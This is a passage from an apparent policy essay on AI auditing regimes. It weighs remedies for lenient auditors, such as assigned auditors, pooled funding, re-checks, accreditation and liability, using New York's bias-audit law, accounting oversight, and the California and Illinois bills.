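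For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had worked with the law. Auditors said they had great difficulty getting data from employers and from the vendors that built the tools. They also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Groves and colleagues blame industry lobbying for the law's definition of covered tools, which was so narrow that most companies considered theirs exempt.

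The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three quarters of the calls didn't reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases.

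The main failure was that employers decided for themselves whether they were covered, and nobody checked. Illinois should do better on this point because computing power and revenue are clearer tests than "substantially assists", and so few companies are involved that the attorney general will notice a missing report. The comptroller's comparison also supports rechecking, since a second look at the same companies found far more than the first.

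### Comparing the remedies

Each of the proposed remedies acts on a different part of the auditor's incentives.

| Remedy | How it helps | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator assigns auditors | Companies can't shop for a lenient auditor or drop a strict one | Few qualified auditors, and the regulator needs the skill to match them to companies |
| Pooled funding | The fee no longer comes from the audited company | Someone has to set the fees, and companies may lobby whoever does |
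| Re-checks | Careless or softened work is more likely to come to light | A second team needs the same secret material |
| Accreditation | Unqualified auditors can't enter, and dishonest ones can lose their status | Nobody has agreed what a qualified AI auditor must know |
| Liability | A bad report can cost the auditor money | Courts need a standard of care, and small auditors may leave the market |
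| Industry standards body | Practitioners write rules quickly and with technical knowledge | The companies may write rules that suit themselves |

Assigning auditors and pooling their funding reduce q, the cost of honesty. Re-checks raise p, while accreditation and liability mainly raise L. An auditor gains from softening its findings when q × V exceeds p × L, so a large accreditation penalty has almost no effect if p is close to zero. This is a reason to put re-checks ahead of accreditation, although the two work well together.

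After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, inspects their work and can punish them. Listed companies and brokers fund it through levies. Each listed company still pays its own auditor, but a committee of its independent directors must choose the firm. The board's inspections find problems even in this old profession. In 46 per cent of the audits it inspected in 2023, it concluded that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support the opinion. The rate for all audits is presumably lower, because the board tends to pick riskier ones.

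Accreditation would test an auditor's competence and impartiality without changing who pays. Desai also wants auditors to disclose commercial ties before work begins, use defined criteria and have others review their work. Accountants have started to adapt their methods. Desai mentions a new service that combines SOC 2, a standard examination of a company's security controls, with technical tests of AI agents that an assessor repeats every quarter. Strict accreditation could favour firms like Schellman, which already have the paperwork, over academics and nonprofits such as METR, which have done much of the most probing work so far. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals bring different skills and that neither group is qualified by default to assess everything.

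Liability has a mixed record, as the European breast implant scandal shows. The French company PIP filled implants with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified its quality system. Hundreds of thousands of women received the implants. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise inspections or test the devices, but had to act on signs of a problem. A French appeals court held TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, more than ten years after the fraud came to light. An AI auditor facing a similar claim could argue that nobody has yet defined what a careful audit involves.

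The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is a more hopeful example of an industry body. American nuclear operators founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Through it they inspect one another's plants, and insurers consider its ratings when setting premiums. The operators had strong reasons to police each other, because another accident could have closed all their plants and a government regulator could step in if they failed. AI companies might have a similar shared interest after a serious accident. Until then, each has more to gain from releasing its next model first than from policing the others.

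For frontier AI, it might be sensible to have an independent public body approve each company's choice of auditor, collect the fees and recheck part of every audit. This would avoid having to assign auditors at random from a very small pool, and would give fairly few people access to secrets.

### Requiring audits before the standards exist

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when there is a standard or a defined set of expectations. The group's *Assessing AI* (2025) adds that whoever commissions an assessment should first decide its purpose, then choose a scope that fits that purpose and an assessor independent enough for how readers will use the result. A broad search for unknown dangers and a test against a fixed rule need different methods, and neither can replace the other. New York's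 bias audits are an example of a mismatch between method and purpose. The law prescribed a precise calculation, but applicants couldn't tell from the result whether a tool was fair.

Some opponents think these conditions rule out legislation for now. The California Chamber of Commerce, whose members include businesses that might need audits, told legislators that AB 1405 was premature. According to Citizen Portal, its witness said that a registry without clear standards would lead to questionable audits and distrust. Goodman and Trehu (2022), critics with no stake in the industry, also warn in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* that vague audits can shield harmful systems by making them look approved.

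Weak rules can also be hard to remove. Once companies have built departments around a standard and auditors have learned to sell it, both have reasons to defend it. A federal law could make this worse by imposing a poor standard on the whole country and stopping states from trying better ones.

An audit can protect a developer legally as well as reputationally. An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. A lenient verifier would then have been selling very valuable legal protection, and its leniency would have made it harder for injured people to win compensation. The final law is considerably better because it lets a court consider an audit but not treat it as decisive, though a clean report may still impress a jury.

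On the other side, Bogen calls California's laws a first step towards a system with more required audits. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, also supported AB 1405 as a good first step and compared AI audits with audits of company accounts. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments but thought California was heading in the right direction. OpenAI has an interest here too, since one national rule would be cheaper to follow than many state ones.

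The history of accounting gives this side its best argument. Congress began requiring audited accounts from companies that sold securities to the public in 1933 and 1934, but the American accounting profession didn't adopt its first general auditing standards until the late 1940s. In between, it emerged that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had reported about $19 million of assets that didn't exist, mostly inventory and money owed by customers. Its auditors had never inspected the inventory. Within months of the discovery, the profession told auditors to inspect stock and contact customers directly. Compulsory audits gave accountants the experience they used to write their standards, but investors relied on some very poor audits in the meantime.

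That record favours starting audits early, provided nobody treats the early ones as proof of safety. It also suggests giving audited companies no legal shield and changing the rules quickly when an audit fails. Illinois has made a small provision for updating its rules by requiring its emergency management agency, from January 2029, to report to the legislature every year on frontier AI safety and recommend any changes to the Act.
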